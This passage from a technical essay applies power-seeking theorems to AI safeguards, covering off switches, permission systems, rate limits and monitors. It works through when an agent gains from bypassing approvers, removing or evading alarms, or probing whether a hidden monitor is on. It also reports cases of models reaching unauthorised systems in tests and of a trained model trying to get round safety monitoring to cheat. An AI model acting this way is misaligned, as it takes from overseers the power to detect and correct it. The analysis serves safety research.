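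Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignore the supervisor, who repeatedly catches them. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but ignores the effect of the current one, so it avoids the place where the supervisor intervenes without learning to behave differently there. Evolution strategies produce an agent that behaves well in simulation so that it gets the chance to exploit the flawed reward in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the worst scores are arguably preferable, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the overseer.

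Ignoring modifications also has a drawback. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that disabled the switch avoided the whisky. A designer can get the desired behaviour in both tests by choosing which intervention to treat as part of the environment. If the algorithm records the agent's intended move and the environment then randomises it, even Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it doesn't work for a supervisor who simulates the agent elsewhere, as in the first test.

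The same decision determines how the power-seeking theorems apply. If the filter is part of the transition function, an optimal agent takes it into account and may have a reason to disable it. Q-learning instead finds the best policy for the environment *without* the filter. To such an agent at the control panel in the ten-room example, both choices seem to lead to ten open rooms, so it has no reason to cancel the rule unless its reward depends on the rule itself. Because it ignores the filter, it may also keep proposing actions that never take effect. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses the same model in causal terms, notes that ignoring how a person may override one's decisions is generally suboptimal. Results about optimal policies in the filtered environment therefore do not cover agents that ignore the filter.

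Relying on safe interruptibility for a strict filter would be risky, because the proof for Q-learning requires the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. If a filter always blocks an action, the agent never updates its estimate for that action, so whether it keeps proposing the action depends on its initial estimate. Orseau and Armstrong address a similar problem by keeping the probability of interruption below 1 during learning and letting it approach 1 only in the limit.

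The property also belongs to particular algorithms. Langlois and Everitt group all methods that search directly for a policy with high total reward with evolution strategies, which adapt to a filter in both ways. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised agent that learns to do well in every deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible, but they leave open whether this is easy for policy-search methods. Gunter and colleagues add that the distinction between agent and environment matters during training but not for an agent with a fixed policy, because later events don't change what it has learned.

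### Permission systems

We model a permission system by adding the agent's set of grants to the state. This set is a restriction variable with more than two values. With five possible permissions, for example, it has 32. The simplest way to include the approver is in the transition function, where a request adds the grant with probability q.

Suppose the robot in the ten-room example needs a grant to enter room 10, and each request succeeds with probability q = 0.25, independently of earlier ones. With unlimited requests, the robot eventually gets the grant with probability 1, after an average of 1/q = 4 requests. An agent that maximises average reward therefore loses no option, and an agent that discounts the future loses only through the delay. If the approver limits the number of requests, the robot may never get the grant.

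| Rule for requests | Chance that room 10 ever opens | At q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask as often as it likes | 1 | 100% |
| At most four requests | 1 − (1 − q)⁴ | 68% |
| One request, and a refusal is final | q | 25% |

A final refusal removes room 10 just as the permanent rule did. If the robot can also bypass the system without penalty, and its reward does not depend on the grants, bypassing it yields more expected reward than making a single request under the 10% of reward functions that rank room 10 highest, unless approval is certain. The gain shrinks as approval becomes more likely. With one request and an approval probability of q = 0.25, it averages 0.068 per step across these functions, three-quarters of the 0.091 gained by cancelling the permanent rule.

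The reassuring result for free retries assumes that the answers are independent. An approver who has considered a request properly will probably give the same answer to the same request tomorrow. If 25% is the chance that the approver's settled view is favourable, asking again after the first answer is useless. Unlimited retries help an agent only if the answer varies for reasons unrelated to the request's merits, such as which member of staff is on duty. An operator who wants refusals to hold will try to eliminate this variation.

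The approver may also withdraw a grant. Suppose this happens with probability r at each step the robot spends in room 10, after which the robot must leave and ask again. Its long-run share of time in room 10 is then q/(q + r), which is 5/6 for q = 0.25 and r = 0.05. The robot can still reach room 10 but can no longer stay there permanently, so Theorem 6.13 has the same difficulty here as with the two chutes. Inclusion still works if the robot can reliably bypass the system and still divide its time in the old way, since it could then either stay in room 10 or leave whenever the approver would have withdrawn the grant.

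### When approval is worth having

An agent never does better by asking permission if the approver is modeled as saying yes with a fixed probability, however good or bad the action is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves this in a model with one robot and one person. The robot can act without permission, which is worth U to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the person allows the action with a fixed probability p that doesn't depend on U, waiting is worth pU on average. This is never more than the larger of U and 0, so the robot can do at least as well without asking.

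The result changes if the person knows something about U that the robot does not. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and only the person knows which. Acting without permission is worth 0 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks, the person allows the action when it is worth +1 and switches the robot off when it is worth −1, so asking is worth 0.5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, with a rational person, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

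A real approver makes mistakes. Let P be the probability the robot assigns to the action being worth +1 rather than −1, and let A be the probability that the approver judges the action correctly in either case.

| Choice | Expected value | P = 0.5, A = 1 | P = 0.9, A = 1 | P = 0.9, A = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2P − 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ask | P + A − 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
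| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When P is at least 1/2, asking beats acting only if A is greater than P, meaning that the approver is more likely to be right about the action than the robot would be by assuming that it is good. As the robot grows more confident, the benefit of asking shrinks even with a perfect approver, from 0.5 at P = 0.5 to 0.1 at P = 0.9 and 0.01 at P = 0.99. A small drawback to asking, such as a delay, would then be enough to make the robot act without asking.

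Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It should not offer the child an off switch, since the task is clear and the child's judgement is poor. They also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over the best alternative is

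**Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)**

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty about U and a responsive person both favour asking, while a strong expectation of being overruled counts against it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

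This does not contradict the power-seeking theorems, because the game assumes a different kind of agent. Its robot tries to satisfy the person's preferences but is unsure what they are. The theorems cover reward functions that may be unrelated to the approver's wishes. If an agent's reward is unrelated to those wishes, the approver's answer carries no information about it. The answer can then be treated as having a fixed probability again, so asking is never better than the best alternative. The game also assumes a single decision, a robot that describes its plan honestly and follows it, and no penalty for asking.

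The main objection is that the robot has a reason to defer only while it is uncertain. In the game, the person's decision is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself. Once it had learned all it could, it would no longer need the person's answer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites this as the "problem of fully updated deference".

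Making the robot permanently unsure can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this happens when the robot has more uncertainty than its evidence justifies, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Misplaced confidence also does harm. Suppose a design error leads a robot to assign a probability of 0.99 to an action being good when it is equally likely to be bad. With an approver who is right 95% of the time, the robot calculates that asking is worth 0.94 and acting 0.98, so it bypasses the approver in the kind of case for which its designers wanted one. Asking would in fact have been worth 0.45, and acting is worth 0.

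The robot in the Off-Switch Game benefits from hearing the approver's judgement, and it would benefit just as much if the approver could only give advice. If the robot could remove the lock and still consult the approver, it could follow the advice when that seemed best and ignore it otherwise. Removing the lock would then preserve all its options and add new ones, which is another case of inclusion. The Off-Switch Game rules this out because its robot must either submit to the person's decision or act without hearing it, but a permission system might not. The game therefore gives an agent a reason to keep an informed approver available, but no reason to preserve the approver's power to refuse if the agent could get the advice without it.

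## Rate limits and quotas

A permission system settles whether an agent may take an action. A rate limit settles how soon or how often, and developers use the name for three mechanisms that affect the theorems differently:

- A *delay* makes the agent wait before it reaches a state.
- A *frequency cap* limits how often the agent can visit a state, however long it goes on running.
- A *quota* gives the agent a fixed total that runs out.

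### Counters and timers

If a robot may open a door only three times, whether it can open the door again depends on how many times it has already opened it. The robot's position alone doesn't contain that information, so the model isn't Markov until the modeller adds a counter or timer to the state.

| Limit | What the state must record |
|---|---|
| Delay | Steps left to wait |
| Frequency cap | Steps until the next permitted visit |
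| Quota | Uses left |
| Deadline | Steps left before time runs out |

*Timing is Everything* (2022) does this for an agent with a fixed number of actions, subtracting each action from the total and treating the remainder as part of the state. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, apply the method to language model agents. After each turn, they subtract what it used, measured in steps, calls to other software, or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), whether a state is feasible for the agent depends on the budget it has left in that state.

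Some caps require the state to store more than one number. Under a rule of "at most 10 calls in any 60 steps", the state must record which of the last 59 steps contained a call. *Rate limits*, Anthropic's documentation for the Claude API, describes a simpler method called a token bucket. The customer draws on an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum, so the state needs to store only the current level of the allowance.

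An agent that cannot see its quota counter faces a partially observable problem, which the 2021 theorems do not cover. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the same partial observability for deadlines. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't distinguish states that differ only in the remaining time, so it seems to the agent that the run could end at random in any state.

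The examples below assume that the agent can see the counter and that a room's reward doesn't depend on it. If every reading of the counter had its own reward, the counter would inflate the number of options, as the log of past actions did.

### Delay

Suppose a robot earns nothing until it settles in an end state, and a rate limit makes it take five steps to get there instead of one. The rewards start four steps later, so their discounted value is multiplied by γ⁴, which is 0.961 at γ = 0.99 and 0.656 at γ = 0.9.

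This can change where the robot goes. Suppose it can choose between end state A, one step away, and end state B, five steps away, with independent uniform rewards. Without the delay, half of reward functions favour B. With the delay, the robot chooses B only if γ⁴ × R(B) > R(A), which holds for 33% of reward functions at γ = 0.9 and 48% at γ = 0.99.

The loss vanishes as γ approaches 1. Like the corridor on the way to the workshop, a delay of any finite length makes no difference to an agent that maximises average reward, so it cannot affect the conclusions of Theorem 6.13 or its corollary. The delay does matter to agents that discount. At any γ between 0 and 1, the half of the robots that prefer B would all gain from removing it, but at γ = 0.99 none would gain more than 0.04 per step on the scale that POWER uses.

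### Frequency caps

The example that Turner and colleagues use to introduce POWER contains a frequency cap. It works like a robot that can stay home or go next door, but must come straight back after going next door. The robot can therefore be next door at most every other step. This cap needs no separate timer, because the robot's position already shows whether it has to leave.

If home has the higher reward, the robot stays, and the cap costs it nothing. If next door has the higher reward, the best it can do is alternate. It collects the larger of the two rewards on the next step, the home reward on the step after that, and so on. The larger reward averages 2/3 and the home reward 1/2, which gives

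**POWER(home, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)**

Turner and colleagues compare this state with one from which the robot can go next door and remain there, and with shutdown.

| Situation | POWER at γ = 0.9 | POWER at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.667 | 2/3 (0.667) |
| Next door at most every other step | 0.588 | 7/12 (0.583) |
| Shut down | 0.500 | 1/2 (0.500) |

The robot can still reach every state under the cap, but at γ = 1 the cap removes half of the POWER that the robot would lose by shutting down. Counting non-dominated options doesn't reveal this loss either, because the robot has two of them with or without the cap. The capped robot's are staying at home and alternating. If the cap is removed, alternating is still possible but becomes dominated, and the two non-dominated options are staying at home and staying next door.

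Unlike a delay, a frequency cap matters to an agent that maximises average reward, because it permanently changes the share of time the agent can spend in a state. Lifting the cap adds options without removing any, so option-set inclusion holds if the agent gives up nothing to lift it.

A tighter cap reduces the robot's POWER more. If the robot may be next door on only one step in every *k*, its POWER at γ = 1 is 1/2 + 1/(6*k*). At *k* = 10 this is 0.517, barely higher than under shutdown. For every *k* above 1, half of reward functions favour lifting the cap, namely those that rank next door above home. Tightening the cap from every second step to every tenth raises the average gain from lifting it, among that half, from 0.17 to 0.30 per step.

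### Quotas

With a quota, the gap between the size of the loss and the number of reward functions affected can be much wider. Suppose a robot starts at the root of a binary tree, where each move takes it down one of two branches. It must use its whole budget of moves, then stays where it is. The end states have independent uniform rewards, and γ is close to 1.

| | 5 moves | 10 moves |
|---|---|---|
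| End states within reach | 32 | 1,024 |
| POWER at the root | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| Reward functions whose best end state is in this set | 3% | 97% |

(The 0.970 and the 97% are both 32/33, a coincidence that arises because 1,024 is 32 squared.)

The smaller quota lowers POWER by only 0.029, because the best of 32 random rewards is already very high. But the larger quota is better for 97% of reward functions, because a set 32 times as large nearly always contains something slightly better. POWER averages the size of the gains, while the 97% includes every reward function with a gain, whether it is 0.001 or 0.5. The next table compares these results with two rules from the ten-room example.

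| Restriction | POWER lost | Share that favour lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on one of ten rooms | 0.009 | 10% |
| Quota of 5 moves instead of 10 | 0.029 | 97% |
| Next door at most every other step | 0.083 | 50% |
| Ban on nine of ten rooms | 0.409 | 90% |

The quota ranks near the bottom of these safeguards by lost POWER, but at the top by the share of reward functions that favour lifting the restriction. Neither ranking is enough to predict resistance, since an agent also has to find lifting the restriction worth the trouble. If having the larger quota lowered the robot's reward by 0.05 in every later step, the share favouring it would fall from 97% to 19%, and a reduction of about 0.02 would be enough to remove its majority. In the shutdown example, the majority survived until the reduction reached about 0.4. Most reward functions may therefore favour a larger quota even when the incentive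 to get it is very weak.

The smaller quota is better for 3% of reward functions only because the robot must use its whole budget. If the robot could stop anywhere in the tree, it could end at any of 2,047 places with ten moves, including all 63 it could reach with five. The larger quota would then be strictly better for 97% of reward functions and worse for none.

The modeller must also decide what happens when the quota runs out. In the tree, the robot stays where it is. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) instead makes exhausting the budget an absorbing, or terminal, state. If all overspending leads to one such state, exhaustion is formally the same as shutdown, and the corollary about self-loop states applies to it. As long as the agent has other states where it can stay without using any of the budget, most reward functions favour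 never exhausting it. This result bears on tampering only if the model also contains an action that raises the quota. If every action uses some of the quota, the agent runs out whatever it does, so an agent that maximises average reward is indifferent to the quota's size.

### Deadlines

A delay that makes no difference in the long run can remove most of an agent's options if there is a deadline. If the robot in the tree has ten steps, after which it stays where it is, and each move takes one step, it can make ten moves and reach any of 1,024 end states. A four-step delay at the start leaves time for only six moves, which lead to 64 end states. For 94% of reward functions, the best of all these end states is among the 1,024, so removing the delay is optimal. Without the deadline, the delay would make no difference at γ = 1.

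Deadlines have the same effect on frequency caps. If the robot may move only every other step, it can make five moves in ten steps, so the cap is equivalent to the quota of five from the previous example. A designer who slows an agent down to leave its options intact therefore needs to know whether the agent's goal has a deadline. A robot that must deliver a part by Friday has more reason to remove a one-week delay than one that wants to deliver as many parts as possible over an unlimited future.

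The loss appears in average-reward results only if the outcome lasts beyond the deadline. If every run ends in the same Off state, all policies have the same long-run average, because rewards before the deadline don't affect it. A modeller would have to use a discount rate below 1 to see any incentive.

### Limits on current AI agents

Developers of AI models use all three mechanisms, often together. OpenAI's *Rate limits* explains that its limits are meant to prevent misuse, share access fairly and manage load, and Anthropic's page gives similar reasons. Neither page presents the limits as a way to contain an agent. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced spending cap for a single agent run on Anthropic's platform, which pauses the session when the agent reaches the cap. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a softer version, in which the model receives a running countdown of the tokens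 it has left for a task.

| Limit | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| 4,000 to 13,000 requests a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, depending on the customer's tier (Anthropic) | Frequency cap |
| An instruction to wait a stated number of seconds before retrying (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Delay |
| $500 to $200,000 of spending a month on the standard tiers (Anthropic) | Quota that refills |
| A maximum cost for one session (Avilla) | Quota |
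| A countdown of tokens for one task (Anthropic) | Advisory, with no enforcement |

A monthly quota that refills works like a frequency cap over a long enough period. When a customer reaches Anthropic's spending cap, usage pauses until the first day of the next month. A patient agent loses nothing permanently, but an agent with a deadline before then could miss it. The customer can also request a higher cap, and an operator can raise, lower or remove a session budget, so both limits are partly permission systems.

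Waiting helps with only some of these limits. A quota or billing error requires developers to take action, and OpenAI tells them not to retry after one. It also warns that failed requests count towards the per-minute limit, so an agent that keeps resending a blocked request can prolong its own delay. According to the same page, an expired deadline can stop retries altogether.

How much a cap restricts an agent also depends on what it counts. OpenAI advises customers who have reached their limit on requests, but not on tokens, to put several tasks into each request. Anthropic's limits exclude most text that the system has recently stored and can reuse, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute could process 10 million if 80% of them came from storage. These are legitimate ways to save capacity, but they show that a cap on one kind of action doesn't necessarily limit what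 an agent achieves, because the agent may be able to get the same result another way.

The token countdown is a different kind of restriction because the agent can continue after it reaches zero. It doesn't change the transition function or take away any options, so under the theorems an agent has no reason to remove it. Whether the agent complies depends on its training.

Lamb and colleagues compared training with enforced and unenforced budgets. They told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn and rewarded them for completing tasks. One method stopped each training run at the budget. Another let the agent overspend but replaced its reward with −1 whenever it did, even if it completed the task. Agents trained with that fixed penalty generally kept to their budgets best without enforcement. A penalty that grew smoothly with overspending most often gave the highest success within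 a given budget.

The two methods would also create different incentives for an agent that maximised its training reward, though a trained agent may not do this. An agent whose runs stop at the budget gains from a larger budget whenever its task needs more calls than the budget allows. An agent that gets −1 for overspending gains nothing from extra calls while its stated budget stays the same, so disabling the enforcement alone would not help it. It could still gain from a higher stated budget, so it might have a reason to influence whoever sets the budget.

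## Monitoring

Filters, permission systems and rate limits change what an agent can do or how soon it can do it, but a monitor may leave every action unchanged. Its effect on the agent's options depends on what happens after a forbidden act, and the MDP has to represent each of the four common arrangements differently.

| Arrangement | What follows a forbidden act | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
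| Passive log | A record, on which nobody acts during the run | None |
| Alarm | Immediate shutdown, if the alarm fires | The act becomes a gamble |
| Delayed review | The agent carries on until a person decides | The gamble resolves some steps later |
| Hidden monitor | Any of these, but the agent doesn't know whether anything is watching | The agent acts on beliefs instead of known states |

Developers run several of these at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the combination the company uses, which it extended after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In its riskier test environments, a classifier (a program trained to recognise a category of behaviour) looks for attempts to break out. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For most other internal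 use of its most capable agents, Anthropic relies on offline monitoring, which doesn't intervene as the agent works.

### Passive logs

Monitoring doesn't change any transition in the task if nobody acts on the log during the run. With a camera in the corridor, the unrestricted robot in the ten-room example can still settle in any room, and its POWER is still 0.909. If its reward function doesn't depend on the recording, the robot has no reason to interfere with the camera.

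Few logs stay passive forever, because people keep them in order to read them. Anthropic ran automated monitors over stored transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had exploited faults in the test environments. It began fixing the faults, but the runs were already over. An agent that cares only about its current run loses nothing when someone reads the log later. If its goal extends to later runs, the log's contents may change its prospects, and the modeller should treat the reader as an alarm with a long delay.

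### An alarm that can miss

Suppose an agent chooses once between two end states, *permitted* and *forbidden*. If it tries to reach the forbidden state, an alarm fires with probability d and sends the agent to *shutdown* instead. Anthropic's classifier works roughly like this, since it stops actions before they take effect. Rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1.

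Whenever d is below 1, the agent can still enter the forbidden state with positive probability, so that state remains reachable. If the agent has no off switch of its own, the alarm also adds shutdown to the states the agent can reach. The table gives the agent's POWER before it chooses, with and without its own off switch.

| Chance of detection | No off switch of its own | Own off switch |
|---|---|---|
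| 0% | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.721 |
| 50% | 0.646 | 0.698 |
| 75% | 0.651 | 0.680 |
| 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |

If the agent cannot shut itself down, it loses POWER as detection rises to 50%, then regains all of it by 100%. At 100%, trying for the forbidden state reliably leads to shutdown. The agent has therefore swapped one end state for another with equally good prospects, as it does under a filter that ends the run.

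At 50%, the attempt is worth the average of two random rewards. Its expected value is 1/2, the same as for a single random reward, but extreme values are rarer, and an agent that can fall back on the permitted state benefits from extremes. If the attempt is worth y, the better of the two choices is worth (1 + y²)/2 on average. The expected value of y² is 1/3 for a single uniform reward and 7/24 for the average of two, so POWER is 2/3 at either end of the column and 31/48, or about 0.646, in the middle.

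If an agent can already shut itself down, the alarm adds no new option, so POWER falls by the full amount. A software agent can usually end its own task, so this is the fairer comparison in most cases, as it was with filters.

Option-set inclusion ranks the monitored and unmonitored situations only when the agent has its own off switch. Without the switch, only the unmonitored agent can be sure of reaching the forbidden state, and only the monitored agent can reach shutdown. Each has an option the other lacks, so the inclusion relation in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* leaves this pair unranked, as it does many others. With the switch, an unmonitored agent can imitate any alarm. For example, it can match a 50% detection rate by tossing a coin to decide whether to enter the forbidden state or shut itself down. The monitored agent can't imitate the unmonitored one, because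 it can't be sure of reaching the forbidden state. An agent facing a weak alarm can imitate one facing a stronger alarm in the same way, so inclusion ranks every pair of detection rates.

POWER reflects any of this only if it is measured before the choice. Turner and colleagues rate an action with uncertain results by the average POWER of the states it may lead to. All three possible results here are terminal states with a POWER of 1/2, so the attempt and the permitted choice get the same rating at every detection rate.

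Suppose the agent could remove the alarm without losing any reward before choosing. If the agent has its own off switch, removal never makes it worse off, and it gains only if the forbidden state has the highest of the three rewards, which is true of a third of reward functions. This share is the same whether the alarm catches 1% of attempts or all of them, but the average gain among those reward functions rises from 0.004 at 1% detection to 0.16 at 50% and 0.25 at 100%.

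With no off switch and 50% detection, a third of reward functions still favour removing the alarm, but a quarter favour keeping it. Agents with reward functions in that quarter prefer shutdown to the forbidden state, and they can reach shutdown only by triggering the alarm.

The alarm in this example checks once. An alarm that checks at every step is much worse for a patient agent. Suppose each step in the forbidden state carries a 1% chance of permanent shutdown from the next step on. At γ = 0.99, this is almost exactly as bad for the agent as a single check with a 50% chance of detection. As γ approaches 1, it becomes as bad as certain detection, because the agent can enter the forbidden state but can't stay there indefinitely. Under Corollary 6.14, that state would no longer count among those where the agent can stay.

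### Deterring one agent

Averages over reward functions are of little use in predicting whether an alarm will deter a particular agent. For example, an agent might value the permitted state at 0.6, the forbidden state at 1 and shutdown at 0. If an attempt to reach the forbidden state is detected with probability d, and detection leads to shutdown, the attempt has an expected value of 1 − d. The agent therefore makes the attempt only if d is below 40%.

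| Chance of detection | Value of an attempt | What the agent does | Value of removing the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | Attempts | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.6 | Either | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | Chooses the permitted state | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.1 | Chooses the permitted state | 0.4 |

With a 50% chance of detection, the agent can still reach the forbidden state, so it has lost no reachable states. But removing the alarm would raise the agent's value from 0.6 to 1. Its incentive to remove the alarm comes from the chance of detection for an action it has decided not to take, and a list of reachable states doesn't include that probability.

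The last column shows that a better alarm gives this agent more reason to remove it only until detection reaches 40%, when the alarm starts to deter the agent. After that, the gain from removing the alarm stays at 0.4, because the agent is already giving up the forbidden state and loses nothing more when the alarm improves. An operator who raises detection from 50% to 90% therefore gets a wider margin for error without giving the agent more reason to remove the alarm.

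An agent with a reason to remove the alarm may still not try if tampering can also set the alarm off. Suppose tampering leads to shutdown with probability e and otherwise lets the agent enter the forbidden state unhindered. Tampering is then worth 1 − e, and the agent leaves the alarm alone if e is above 40%. If the alarm detected entry into the forbidden state reliably but tampering poorly, the agent would just tamper with the alarm first.

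Evading the monitor works like partly removing it. If the agent finds a way to cut detection from 50% to 20%, it can expect 0.8 from an attempt, 0.2 more than from the permitted state. Training can teach evasion if an agent gets more reward whenever the monitor misses something. When Anthropic adapted its classifier for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

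Anthropic also has some evidence that the motive matters in practice. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a high score, and in simulations the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat on a task. Neither the same model before that training nor any of several publicly available models misbehaved to the same degree in Anthropic's cybersecurity simulations. Because another language model simulated the results of every action, these findings are better evidence of what a model will try than of whether it would succeed against a real monitor. They fit an agent that highly values the forbidden outcome better than they fit any count over all possible goals.

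The 40% threshold depends on how bad shutdown is for the agent. In general, the agent attempts the forbidden state if

**d < (F − P) / (F − S)**

where F, P and S are its values for the forbidden, permitted and shutdown states, and F is the highest. If this agent valued shutdown at 0.5 instead of 0, an alarm would need to catch 80% of attempts to deter it. If it valued shutdown at 0.6 or more, no alarm with any chance of missing would deter it.

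Alarms deter few agents when rewards are random. If an agent can switch itself off and there is no alarm, it enters the forbidden state for a third of reward functions. With a 50% chance of detection, the attempt is still best for a quarter, and when detection is almost certain, it is best for a sixth. The agents in that sixth rank the forbidden state first and shutdown second, so they prefer the penalty to obeying. Alarms will deter agents more easily than these fractions suggest if the agents can pursue their goals only while running, because shutdown will then usually rank low.

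### Review that comes later

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that uses both automation and people. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the activity surfacing. The most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

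Suppose reviewers catch every forbidden act, but only after the agent has spent k steps in the forbidden state. On the scale that POWER uses, an attempt is worth 1 − γ^k to the agent that values shutdown at 0. It attempts the act if this value exceeds 0.6, which requires a delay of at least 9 steps at γ = 0.9 and at least 92 at γ = 0.99. Slow but reliable review therefore deters only patient agents.

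That result assumes that shutdown undoes what the agent wanted to achieve. Suppose the agent wants a file to become public and can send it before anyone looks. Review then leads to a state in which the agent is off and the file is public, which differs from one in which the agent is off and the file is private. If the agent values the first state at 1, it loses nothing by being caught, even if review is certain. A modeller who includes only one shutdown state omits this difference and will overestimate deterrence. Blocking the action before it takes effect, as Anthropic's classifier does, avoids the problem for the attempts it catches.

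Review also takes a lot of computing power, which is a reason to check only a sample. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the figure varies widely. Anthropic says that before the incidents it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. If reviewers read half of all transcripts and recognise four in five of the violations in them, the overall chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, at which the agent in the example is exactly undecided.

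False alarms give even a harmless agent a reason to object to monitoring. Suppose an agent in the permitted state has a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm that shuts it down for good, which lowers the value of that state from 0.6 to 0.54. An agent with no interest in the forbidden state would then gain 0.06 by removing the alarm. The agent that values the forbidden state at 1 would gain 0.46, and deterring it would require a detection probability above 46%, because false alarms make obeying less attractive.

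False alarms lower the value of a state less when people can reverse the stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a long session as a whole, pauses it at signs of trouble and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. With a five-step pause and γ = 0.99, the same 10% rate of false alarms lowers the value of the permitted state only from 0.6 to 0.597.

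But a lenient response to false alarms preserves deterrence only to the extent that the reviewer can tell them from real attempts. If an agent caught in a real attempt also sat out five steps and then returned to permitted work, being caught would be worth 0.57 to it instead of 0, and only a detection rate above 93% would deter it.

### When the agent cannot see the monitor

Some of OpenAI's detectors monitor a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text. Such a detector need not add anything to the agent's input, so the agent may have no direct evidence of whether one is running. The agent's behavior then depends on its beliefs about whether it is being monitored.

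Let b be the probability the agent assigns to a monitor being on, and suppose a monitor that is on catches every attempt. The agent that values the three states at 0.6, 1 and 0 now attempts the forbidden state if b is below 40%. At b = 10% it makes the attempt, and the monitor catches it if it is on. At b = 50% the agent stays with the permitted state even if no monitor exists. An operator can therefore get the full deterrent effect without a monitor by persuading the agent that one may be on, for as long as the agent believes it.

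Keeping a monitor secret also weakens the agent's incentive to tamper with it. The agent values removing any monitor at 0.1 when b = 10%, and at zero when it is certain that nobody is watching. Secrecy also shows the operator what the agent does when it thinks it is alone. To prevent more forbidden acts, the operator would have to announce the monitor, which gives the agent more reason to interfere with it.

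At b = 50%, the agent would also benefit from knowing whether the monitor is on. If it learns that the monitor is off, it takes the forbidden state and gets 1. Otherwise it gets 0.6. The average is 0.8, compared with 0.6 without knowing. The gain of 0.2 is half the 0.4 it would get from removing the monitor. An agent might therefore look for monitors before it had any plan to disable one.

To describe this in general, a modeller uses a partially observable MDP, in which the agent doesn't see the state s but receives an observation o whose probability depends on it. The standard method turns this back into an ordinary MDP by treating the agent's *belief* as the state. A belief b assigns a probability b(s) to each underlying state. After the agent takes action a and observes o, its new belief is

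**b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)**

Here T is the original transition function, O gives the probability of each observation, and Pr(o | b, a) is the overall probability of observing o after taking action a with belief b. Dividing by Pr(o | b, a) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each possible observation leads to one new belief, so Pr(o | b, a) also gives the transition probabilities between beliefs. The new model is Markov because the belief contains everything in the agent's history that helps to predict the future.

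Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a monitor is on. When on, the monitor detects 80% of violations, large or small, and shows a warning when it detects a small one. The agent estimates its chance of being detected at 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, so it does not attempt the forbidden state. It then commits a small violation and sees no warning. The probability that the monitor was on but missed the violation is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability that it was off is 0.4. The agent therefore lowers its estimate that the monitor is on to 0.12/0.52, or about 23%. Its estimated chance of being detected falls to 18%, and it attempts the forbidden state. If the monitor had reported only to people, the lack of a warning would have given the agent no evidence, and the agent's estimate that the monitor was on would have stayed at 60%.

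The conversion assumes that the agent revises its beliefs correctly. Anthropic's preliminary investigation of its incidents casts some doubt on that assumption for current models. The models had been told at the start that their environments were simulated, and when they later found evidence of a real internet connection, they may have interpreted it to fit that belief. An agent that treated evidence of a monitor the same way would be hard to deter, however good the monitor was.

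### Permuting rewards over beliefs

Once beliefs are states, it is tempting to apply the power-seeking theorems to them directly and shuffle rewards among beliefs. The shuffles mostly produce nonsense, because a belief's reward isn't free to vary. It has to be the average of the rewards of the underlying states, weighted by their probabilities:

**ρ(b) = Σ_s b(s) R(s)**

Suppose an agent has entered the forbidden state and does not know whether a reviewer has flagged it. The reward for being there is 1 if it is unflagged and 0 if it is flagged. The reward of the agent's belief is therefore 1 if it is sure nobody has flagged it, 0 if it is sure somebody has, and 0.5 if it thinks the two are equally likely. These three rewards can be assigned to the three beliefs in six ways, but only two come from a reward function over the underlying states, because the undecided belief's reward must be halfway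 between the other two. With five evenly spaced beliefs and five evenly spaced rewards, only two of the 120 possible assignments do.

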